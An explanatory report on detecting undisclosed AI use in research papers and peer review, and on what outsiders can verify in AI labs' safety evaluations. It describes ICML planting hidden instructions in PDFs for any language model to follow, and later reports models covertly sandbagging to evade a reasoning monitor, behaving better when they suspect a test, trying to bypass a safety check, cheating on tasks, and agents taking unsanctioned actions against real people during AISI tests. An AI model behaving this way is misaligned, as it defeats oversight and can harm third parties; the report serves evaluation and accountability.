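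The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how common invented references are, without accusing anyone in particular. The team tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed articles. Some references never match because of typos or obscure sources, so the team subtracted the failure rate from before chatbots. If 1% of references failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% did in 2025, for instance, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented.

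By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued for the last four months. They consider this a lower bound because they looked only for nonexistent titles. Their search would miss a real title with the wrong authors, like the example from computing education.

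Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references get past arXiv's moderators. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of these references remained in the published versions. Many papers contain only one or two, which is more consistent with authors taking a chatbot's suggestions without looking them up than with a few people faking whole papers.

An invented reference is strong but not conclusive evidence of AI use, since people garbled references long before chatbots. The ACL organisers avoided the issue by treating a nonexistent reference as a violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". Such a reference shows that the authors didn't check that source, but not that their results are wrong. Looking for invented references won't catch anyone who looks up every reference, no matter how much of the paper a chatbot wrote. It also doesn't show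 whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

### Leftover chatbot text

Sometimes an author pastes a chatbot's answer into a paper without removing the chatbot's remarks to its user. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes an example from arXiv's Thomas Dietterich, in which the chatbot offers "a 200 word summary" and asks whether the user would like any changes. arXiv counts such remarks as grounds for its one-year ban.

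Anyone can search papers for typical chatbot remarks left in by mistake. A paper about chatbots might quote the same words on purpose, but false accusations should be rare as long as someone reads the passage. A leftover remark is much better evidence of AI use than a detector score. It also shows that nobody proofread that passage properly, but not how much of the rest came from the chatbot or whether the journal would have allowed it. An author can defeat the search by deleting the remark, which takes a few seconds.

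### The hidden phrases at ICML

The machine-learning conference ICML set out to detect AI use by its reviewers rather than rely on traces they left by accident. For 2026, reviewers under Policy A had agreed not to use a language model at all, while those under Policy B could use one to understand a paper and polish their review.

The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then added invisible text to the paper's PDF instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain the phrases.

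Agarwal and colleagues report that the phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers. A person read every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. The conference deleted all 795. It also removed 51 reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

ICML expects authors who submit papers to supply a reviewer in return, called a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the AI policy can lose all the papers on which they are an author. The same document forbids authors to hide instructions to language models in their papers, though the organisers did this themselves.

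### Why so few innocent reviewers were at risk

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* because they wanted a test that works no matter how people write. If a conference instead searched for phrases that chatbots overuse, it would keep accusing any reviewer who happens to like those phrases.

A random draw removes this risk. Suppose the organisers draw one phrase for each paper from a list of 1,000, and a reviewer's own words happen to include two phrases from the list. Because the draw doesn't depend on her, the chance that the organisers picked one of her two is 2 in 1,000, even if she writes like a chatbot or English is her second language.

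Small risks of a false flag add up over thousands of reviews. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. To keep the chance of any false flag in 10,000 reviews below 1%, each review could carry a risk of only one in a million. A test that uses a list of 1,000 phrases can't reduce the risk below one in 1,000, so under this correction it could never flag anyone.

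Rao and colleagues instead count how often phrases from the list occur across all the reviews, before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. If a set of human-written reviews contains ten occurrences in total, the chance that any of them is the phrase that belongs to the paper being reviewed is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. When the total is too high, the procedure sets aside some of the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it. The team tested this on more than 10,000 reviews without hidden marks and got no false positives.

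The two phrases came from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair being chosen was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even a single Policy A review at one in 10,000. That estimate covers only coincidental matches, but the human readers addressed the most obvious other explanation. A flag was also enough to show that a reviewer had broken the rule, because these reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. A detector score gives an editor neither of these advantages.

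The penalty was less precise than the test, because most papers in this field have several authors and some people probably lost a paper over a coauthor's review they had never seen.

### Why 795 is a minimum

The number of Policy A reviews that involved AI must be higher than 795, for several reasons:

- The instruction was publicly known for almost the entire review period, so a careful reviewer could remove it or delete the phrases.
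- Models don't always obey it. In ICML's own tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. At exactly 80%, about 1,000 reviewers' uploads would have been needed to produce 795 flagged reviews.
- It works only if the reviewer gives the chatbot the PDF. Someone who typed in her own notes and asked for a review would leave no mark.
- A reviewer who had a chatbot explain the paper and then wrote the review herself would probably leave none either.

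Rao and colleagues' most effective mark, a made-up citation such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)", appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews on average. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. But these were older models, and the researchers didn't test a reviewer who knew exactly what to delete.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which allowed AI. The rate among reviews by people who had promised not to use AI must therefore be higher than 1%.

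Journals can't mark manuscripts in the same way. A conference can mark the PDF because it supplies the document that a lazy reviewer will upload, but an author starts from her own notes and data, which editors have no chance to mark. Most journals also allow authors some AI use, so even with a perfect mark, the editor would still have to find out what the author had used AI for.

### ICLR used detectors to sort cases

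Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a scan that classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and 9% of the papers as more than half AI text.

ICLR's organisers promised in November 2025 to act only on concrete evidence. According to their later retrospective, they ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classed as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality, much as they would if a review was only a few lines long. ICLR didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgments were sound and who had only used AI to help with the wording. It will drop reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews.

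Requiring two detectors to agree should prevent some false accusations. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 0.01% of them. But Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero respond to some of the same features of a text, so their mistakes probably overlap and the benefit is probably smaller.

For papers, ICLR also sent high detector scores to the area chairs, but it relied mainly on checking references. An area chair looked at each reference flagged by the software, and the program chairs then checked it again, so at least three people reviewed every affected paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed invented references and let authors appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for procedural or content violations. ICLR says invented references partly explain the high rate, but it doesn't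 give a separate count for them.

This is much fairer to authors than relying on a score, but it also changed what ICLR was enforcing. In November the organisers said they would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. In the retrospective, they write that they enforced their AI rules largely by flagging reviews and finding nonexistent references. An author who hid her use of a chatbot but cited only real papers probably ran little risk of being rejected for it.

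### Drafts and questions

Records of how a paper was written can help show what the author used AI for, which the other methods leave open. A version history might show that she had developed her argument by March and used a chatbot to reword it in April. That would clear her if a detector had flagged the paper because of permitted editing. Karr and colleagues recommend checking the drafting history whenever a detector raises suspicion.

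NeurIPS gave authors this option for 123 papers. A version history can't show where the ideas in the earliest draft came from, because an author can retype a chatbot's suggestions from another window. An honest author who works offline and overwrites her files would have no history to show. The announcement came before the appeals, so we can't tell from it how many authors were in that position.

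An editor can also question the authors, as Mirończuk suggests. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that an editor at the machine-learning journal *TMLR* asked authors about their own paper and they couldn't answer. Its examples of suitable questions include what a symbol stands for and which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract.

Almost anyone who wrote a paper could answer these questions, so being unable to is a bad sign whatever the explanation. An editor should still ask the right person, since a co-author who only collected the data might not know the notation. But correct answers don't show that the author wrote the paper. Someone could have a chatbot write all of it, study it until she could defend every line, and still have broken a rule that required her to disclose the chatbot's use.

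## When checking is worth its cost

An editor can learn more from drafts and interviews than from a detector score, but they take hours, and many of the authors examined will have done nothing wrong. Economists have modeled similar problems since the 1960s, starting with how inspectors might verify arms-control agreements. Their models help show which claims need checking, and how often an inspector has to check before people can expect to do better by being honest.

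### Claims that authors can prove, and claims they can't

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and buyers can count them afterwards, so he may stay silent but can't lie without being caught. If he promises "at least six", buyers will assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, they will assume the box is empty. He therefore discloses the true number, even if no law requires it.

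In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also points out that the result assumes a lot, since the buyer must be able to verify each fact as well as the statement "I have reported everything I know".

A claim is cheap talk when nobody can check it and the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still be informative, but the speaker will be vague, and listeners learn less the more the speaker's interests differ from theirs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extreme cases, in which listeners get full information if the two sides want the same thing and none if they want opposite things.

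An author's claim that she used no AI, or used it only for grammar, is close to cheap talk, meaning a claim that is as easy to make when false as when true. Even an honest author can't prove it, so readers can't treat a lack of proof as a sign that she is lying. An admission is more credible, because few people would invent something that might count against them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats provable claims and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. A false denial belongs between them, since most people dislike lying and there is some chance of getting caught. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* concludes that voluntary disclosure won't lead to a workable standard under these conditions.

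If a doctor can share the data and code from her blood-pressure trial and doesn't, readers may reasonably wonder why.

Grossman also considers quality that is too costly to verify. Buyers can't easily judge a car's build quality, but they can tell when the car breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. arXiv's ban works similarly by punishing visible defects such as invented references.

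### How often an editor has to look

Suppose an author gains g by hiding her AI use. The journal audits a share a of papers, an audit catches a concealer with probability d, and anyone caught loses P. If she cares only about these costs and benefits, honesty pays when:

a × d × P > g

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a journal. Let g be 1 and P be 20, so the penalty for getting caught is 20 times the gain from concealment. If an audit catches a concealer 80% of the time, the journal has to audit more than 1 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or about 6% of papers. If an audit catches a concealer only 10% of the time, the journal has to audit more than half.

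*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a version in which someone who gets caught also loses the gain. Here, that lowers the required rates only slightly, to 6.0% and 48%.

Honest authors can lose from audits too. If a share f of the honest authors who are audited are wrongly found guilty, each honest author can expect to lose a × f × P. The table uses assumed values of 2% for f and $500 for the cost of an audit.

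| | Audits catch 80% | Audits catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers audited, out of 10,000 | 625 | 5,000 |
| Authors wrongly punished if all 10,000 are honest | About 13 | 100 |
| Expected loss for each honest author | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Cost of audits per submission | $31 | $250 |

If the audits persuade a fifth of all authors to disclose AI use they would have hidden, each extra honest statement costs about $156 with the better audit and $1,250 with the worse one. Since a disclosure is weak evidence of whether the findings are right, even $156 seems a lot.

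A harsher penalty would save the journal money but wouldn't reduce the expected loss for honest authors. If the journal audits only as often as it must, the audit rate a is g ÷ (d × P), and an honest author's expected loss is g × f ÷ d, which doesn't depend on the penalty P. Doubling the penalty halves the number of honest authors punished but doubles each one's loss. To reduce their expected loss, the journal needs better evidence or has to make concealment less tempting.

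A detector alone may be closer to the worse audit for hidden AI use. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied economics working papers from 24 series. A detector of AI-like prose flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. About four in five disclosures mentioned work such as coding or data analysis, which may leave no trace in the wording. Authors who hide their AI use may differ from those who disclose it, but the detector would probably also miss undisclosed AI-written code.

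The journal also has to keep auditing when it finds little. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in models where the inspector decides each time whether to look. When the penalty rises, she inspects less often because she needs to look less, and people break the rule as often as before. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) discusses how an inspector can avoid the paradox by announcing a strategy and committing to it. A journal could do this by publishing its audit rate in advance.

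If audits succeed and fewer authors break the rule, a larger share of those flagged will be innocent, so the journal should demand more evidence before punishing anyone. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) recommends that journals decide, before they see any cases, how many false accusations they will tolerate.

### Where authors don't fit the model

Some authors gain much more from concealment than others. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that honest disclosure hurts authors little when their work is minor and much more when it might be significant. Staiman, in The Scholarly Kitchen, thinks the authors with the least influence have the strongest incentive to stay silent. If g is 5 for some of them, the journal has to audit 31% of papers to deter them, even with the better audit. Auditing 6% would fail to deter some authors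 whose papers are among the most important.

Vague rules cause more trouble because an author who thinks her AI use was too minor to report won't consider the penalty. If an audit catches her, she is punished for a misunderstanding. An author who wants to hide her AI use can write "minimal editorial support", which is hard to prove false because the phrase has no precise meaning. Vague rules therefore lower d and raise f.

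Many people are honest even when nobody checks, but audits could weaken that habit, so auditing a few papers could be worse than auditing none. Suppose the doctor's dislike of lying is worth 1.2 to her. Without audits she discloses, because 1.2 exceeds the gain of 1 from concealing. The journal then audits 3% of papers, which adds 0.48 to her reasons to disclose. But if she starts to think concealment is acceptable as long as she accepts the penalty, her dislike of lying might fall to 0.4. The total would then be 0.88, which is less than 1, so she would conceal.

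The opposite effect is also possible. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) suggests that writers may disclose more when they see others doing so, and ICML's chairs defended their penalties as a way to protect trust. It isn't clear which effect is stronger among researchers, so it makes sense to try audits at a few journals first.

Penalties that fall on co-authors are much harder to justify. If the journal audits just enough to deter, a × d × P equals g, so a concealer's innocent co-author can expect to lose 1. That is 40 times the 0.025 that an honest author can expect to lose from false positives under the better audit. Shared penalties give co-authors a reason to ask each other about AI use. But a statistician in another country can't watch the doctor write, and a journal could get much of the benefit by having each author sign for her own part.

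### Cheaper designs

With random audits, most authors are not inspected. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 research groups competing to publish. The groups that publish most are the most likely to have successors, which inherit their habits, so carelessness spreads. Without audits, nearly every simulation ended with the highest possible rate of false findings. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, at a cost of $169 per published paper, or about $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

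These results are encouraging but depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. One audit in three closed a group down, a far harsher penalty than a retraction. Most of the benefit came from audited groups and their close relatives becoming more careful, a response that Barnett and colleagues had built into the model. They also designed the audits to improve research practice, not to catch fraud.

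Inspections of clinical trials give some idea of what auditors find. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit hospitals and other sites to examine research protocols and records. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* covers 9,481 inspections from 1977 to 2009, most of them to verify data. Of these data audits, 11.2% found no deficiencies. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that the FDA classified only 3% of its clinical research inspections from 2012 through 2020 as finding serious deficiencies. The two figures cover different periods, but together they suggest that records are rarely perfect and that most faults are minor. A journal that treated every gap in a chat log as concealment would therefore punish many honest people.

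The FDA's experience also casts doubt on P. Relias Media's *Study: Clinical trial site violations not reported in peer-reviewed literature* reports Charles Seife's finding that published papers didn't mention serious violations that inspectors had discovered at the trial sites. An audit can't do much damage to an author's reputation if readers never hear about it.

Keeping records for inspection on request would make random audits much more effective. If every author keeps chat logs and drafts, and this raises d from 0.1 to 0.8, the journal can audit 6% of papers instead of 50%. Honest authors also benefit, because they can prove part of what they say. But Milgrom's condition still isn't met, because the records may be incomplete.

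A conference can keep its own record of how reviewers use AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that NeurIPS lets reviewers use only a model it has approved, and only on certain papers, so it could log that use without monitoring anyone's computer. They warn against recording keystrokes, and want any finding to go through several stages, starting with a request for clarification.

A form that asks about specific tasks could make declarations less vague. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest asking for the task, the tool, the stage of the work, and the person who verified the result. An auditor can compare a statement such as "a chatbot wrote the analysis script and Dr Lee tested it" with the records, and ask Dr Lee how she tested the script. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* would set the level of detail by risk, meaning the chance that an AI error goes unnoticed multiplied by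 the damage it would do. The doctor would have to give a full account of using AI for her script, but would not have to declare using it for her commas. Journals would have to explain how they will use the answers, because authors who expect a declaration to bring scrutiny will declare less.

Lowering the stakes of admitting AI use is probably the cheapest option. If g falls from 1 to 0.25, the audit rate needed with the better audit falls from about 6% to 1.6%. Staiman argues against buying detectors partly because they reinforce the idea that AI help with writing is forbidden. If he's right, a journal that screens every paper could raise g while trying to raise d.

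Fourie models the choice for a team of n authors. If b is each author's personal cost of staying silent, s the stigma of having used AI, and r the probability readers already give to a silent paper having used it, each author's net benefit from disclosing is:

b − (s ÷ n) × (1 − r)

With b at 0.3, s at 1 and r at 0.2, a solo author loses 0.5 by disclosing. If r rises to 0.8, she gains 0.1, because silence no longer protects her. A team of four would gain 0.1 even at the lower r, because readers don't know which of them used the tool. The evidence for the team prediction is weak, since Fourie found no detectable difference in disclosure by team size once he compared papers by the same economist. Disclosure in the series run by institutions still rose from zero in 2022 to about one paper in six in 2026.

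*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers didn't penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance, but all of them penalised authors who said AI did all the work. If human reviewers react similarly, the stakes of disclosure will be lowest for the uses that matter least, and authors will find those easiest to admit.

Most journals would probably get the most benefit for their effort by using a form that asks researchers which tasks they used AI for, hiding it from reviewers until they decide, and having editors inspect records for a small random sample of papers. These audits should focus on data and code.

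### The same sums for a handful of labs

An auditor could inspect every leading AI lab, so a can be 1, and honesty is more profitable when d × P exceeds g. But g may be very large. Suppose a lab gains $1 billion by releasing a model on time instead of admitting that it crossed a danger threshold. The penalty has to exceed $2 billion if an audit would catch the concealment half the time, and $10 billion if it would do so one time in ten. The penalty can include more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed data from their AI models, also counts the performance a model loses when the company has to correct it.

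The theory is less developed for audits of AI labs. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves open how its results extend to a finite number of agents and to noisy or partial verification, and an auditor of labs would face both.

With so few labs, the auditor's main choice is which claims to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an audit of a company with 20 controls, such as procedures for protecting data. An auditor who inspects 8 of them and spots a fault 80% of the time has a 32% chance of catching a given faulty control. Over three yearly audits, that rises to 69%. This may be good enough for a lasting fault in a company's data protection, but a dangerous model could be in use for two years before the third audit. Checking the claims with the worst consequences, such as Anthropic's CB-2 judgment, before every release would be safer.

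The auditor should also choose which claims she checks. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer protects himself by assuming that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he heard. Readers of a 200-page system card are in a similar position, but they can't safely make the same assumption, because the lab may never have run the missing test, whereas Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.

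Checking a lab can be worthwhile even if nobody there would lie, because an honest lab can be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a "below the threshold" verdict is mistaken, and that the mistake would cause $10 billion of harm. An audit that catches half of such mistakes is worth $50 million per model, probably far more than it would cost to run. False alarms reduce that value by about $10 million per model if the audit wrongly delays 5% of safe models, at $200 million each. If the audit caught only a tenth of the mistakes, it would be worth $10 million before counting false alarms, and they would cancel that benefit.

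## What outsiders can check in a lab's published safety evaluations

An audit needs the lab's cooperation. Outsiders without it usually have only the system card and the released model, and how much they can check with those depends heavily on the claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is a fair test case because it is long and often candid about its own weak points. One of its main conclusions is that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" in AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to speed up the work of building better AI. OpenAI later decided that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does reach the threshold, so the September judgment may have been close.

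### Repeating two of the tests

OpenAI used five tests for this verdict. In one, the model has to debug 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 out of 41.

In another, PostTrainBench Lite, the model gets a small open-source language model, one graphics processor, internet access and five hours. It has to train the small model to do better on a benchmark, such as a set of maths problems. The score is:

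(trained model's result − untrained model's result) ÷ (reference model's result − untrained model's result)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The reference is a version of the same small model that has already had this kind of training. If the untrained model gets 20% of the problems right, the reference gets 60%, and Astra's version gets 50%, Astra scores 0.75.

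The table lists what a stranger would need to repeat each test, and how much of it OpenAI has published.

| What she needs | Debugging test | PostTrainBench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| The same checkpoint | Not identified | Not identified |
| Whether safeguards were on | Not stated | Not stated |
| The test items | Private | Public: three open models and four known benchmarks |
| Prompts and tools | Private | Tools and time limit public, prompt not given |
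| Elicitation effort | A general statement that OpenAI tried various methods | The same |
| Scoring rule | A percentage, without the standard for a correct fix | Formula public; an AI judge gives cheats 0, but its instructions aren't given |
| Transcripts | Not published | Not published |
| Reasoning from score to "below High" | Score is below an "indicative threshold" | Not explained |

Anyone who can rent the processor and pay for Astra could reproduce much of PostTrainBench Lite, but none of the debugging test. Of the other three tests, one requires OpenAI's own hardware, and another is a small training exercise that an outsider could roughly imitate. The third consists of 72 machine-learning problems, many from public competitions. An outsider could solve the same problems but couldn't work out the score, because OpenAI ranks each solution against solutions it generated itself.

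In 2025, researchers proposed a reporting standard called STREAM to get more of these details into labs' reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. It would help with several rows of the table, but a lab could describe a test perfectly and still keep the questions private. Better reporting would therefore mostly let readers judge a test's design, not check its score.

Longer system cards can also make claims that readers can't check. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" next to Anthropic's. But readers of Anthropic's 200 pages on Mythos 5.1 couldn't test whether an earlier checkpoint was "representative".

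### From a score to "below the threshold"

Even if OpenAI released all 41 faults and an outsider also got 78%, she would still have to decide whether that score is below High. OpenAI explains how it set the threshold for some of its biology tests, for instance at the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. It doesn't explain the threshold for the debugging test or how it combines the five results into one verdict. In an appendix added on 22 September, OpenAI describes the debugging result as below the *Critical* threshold, which is a higher level than High. This may be a slip, and both statements can be true, but a result below Critical is not necessarily below High.

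Forty-one faults is also a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of the faults researchers run into, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. If a threshold fell within that range, it would be hard to tell whether Astra's true rate was above or below it.

Elicitation is never complete, so OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". A lower bound can show that a model is above a threshold, but not that it is below one. An outsider who gets a higher score from Astra than OpenAI did could therefore refute the "below High" rating, but an equal or lower score would show only that both teams failed to find the ability.

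Some verdicts also depend on an earlier card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Similarly, OpenAI skipped separate tests for Critical biological ability in a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every easier test. This is a sensible way to save effort, but if the assessment of the older model was wrong, the newer verdict may be wrong too.

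The thresholds come from safety frameworks, the policies in which labs describe how they identify and manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

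Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider with every log and transcript might still not know what would count as exceeding them. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to check later whether they kept a promise.

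These grades should be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a scheme that one of them had helped write, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded what companies had written down rather than what the companies do, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

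A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 grades, which lets anyone who disagrees with a grade look at the same evidence.

### One model, several scores

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge someone would need to create a biological threat. OpenAI sets its threshold for High at 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, or 90.00% if its refusals count as correct. Those percentages work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals.

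| What happens to the 16 refusals | Score | Compared with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| They count as wrong | 38 of 60, or 63% | Below |
| They are left out | 38 of 44, or 86% | Above |
| They count as right | 54 of 60, or 90% | Above |

OpenAI reports the first and third figures and relies on the third. The second uses the rule that SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, applies to its own biology tests. Counting refusals as failures might make sense for estimating how much help an ordinary user would get. To estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, evaluators should assume that it could have answered the questions it refused, as OpenAI does. That is the cautious choice, and readers can evaluate it because OpenAI published both figures.

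How evaluators score cheating can matter even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

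The software around a model can also change the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that let it use OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the second is closer to what a customer with those features could achieve.

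Allowing several attempts at the same problem also raises a score. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra gets five tries at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. A model that succeeded in 20% of its tries would have a 67% chance of full credit. OpenAI explains the rule, so a careful reader can take it into account.

Outsiders can't detect some other problems. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. A reader of the first edition couldn't have discovered that mistake. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety check in 5% of runs in the original version and 7.3% in the updated version. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting both changes.

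Transcripts can reveal flaws in a test that a table of results can't. In a test of predicting which proteins will bind to a target, OpenAI gave the model five candidates, of which exactly one was right, and didn't tell it how many to look for. Staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out from a label in the test software, which included "single_true", that only one candidate was right. OpenAI is now retiring the test, partly for this reason.

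### When the model suspects a test

An outsider who had everything on the list could repeat a test exactly and still get a misleading answer about how the model behaves outside tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it identifies as tests, but misbehaves in 4% of all other tasks. If it identifies half of a lab's test tasks, the lab will measure a rate of 2%, and so will any outside team that copies the test exactly. If the next model identifies 90% of them, the measured rate will be 0.4%. The new model will look five times safer, though it misbehaves just as often in real use.

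Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, examined Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. At the highest effort setting, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. It kept each conversation up to the final step and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each supply that step, with another AI model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

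When OpenAI dropped every case in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This is fairly good evidence that the test awareness Astra writes down doesn't explain the improvement. Unwritten awareness could still explain it, and OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning far better than earlier models do.

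The same ability could undermine tests of what a model can do. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in this test, and nothing in the card suggests that it held back on the debugging test. But if it had, repeating the debugging test exactly would have produced the same low score.

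An incident in July 2026 is a reason to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had access to the live internet. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, and some of those actions were aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project, as part of a plan to attack its target through software that the target relied on. AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed.

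### What outside testers found in Astra

OpenAI let several outside organizations test Astra before release. Besides Apollo, SecureBio and AISI, these included Irregular, which tests cyberattack abilities, and Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or file can hijack a model. The table compares OpenAI's main conclusions with the outside test results that OpenAI published in the card.

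| OpenAI's conclusion | Outside evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Irregular: solved 86 of 226 challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 | A large improvement, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| High in biology, below Critical | SecureBio: its highest score so far on a virology test | High; no outside verdict on Critical |
| Below High in AI self-improvement | None | Nothing |
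| Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo: falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36%; AISI: attacked outside targets in simulations | Mixed |
| Harder to monitor through its reasoning | AISI: followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% | The conclusion, though AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors |
| Harder to hijack with hidden instructions | Gray Swan: attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% | The conclusion |

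The card contains no outside support for the claim about self-improvement. AISI checked whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no unprompted cases, but that check did not measure how good a researcher Astra is.

The cybersecurity verdict is only partly supported. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on well-defended ("hardened") systems. The evidence that Astra can break into such systems comes from OpenAI's own experts, who watched it find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system without their help.

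The gap matters less because this verdict obliged OpenAI to add costly safeguards. A lab has a much stronger motive to slant a "below the threshold" verdict, and those verdicts have the least outside support here.

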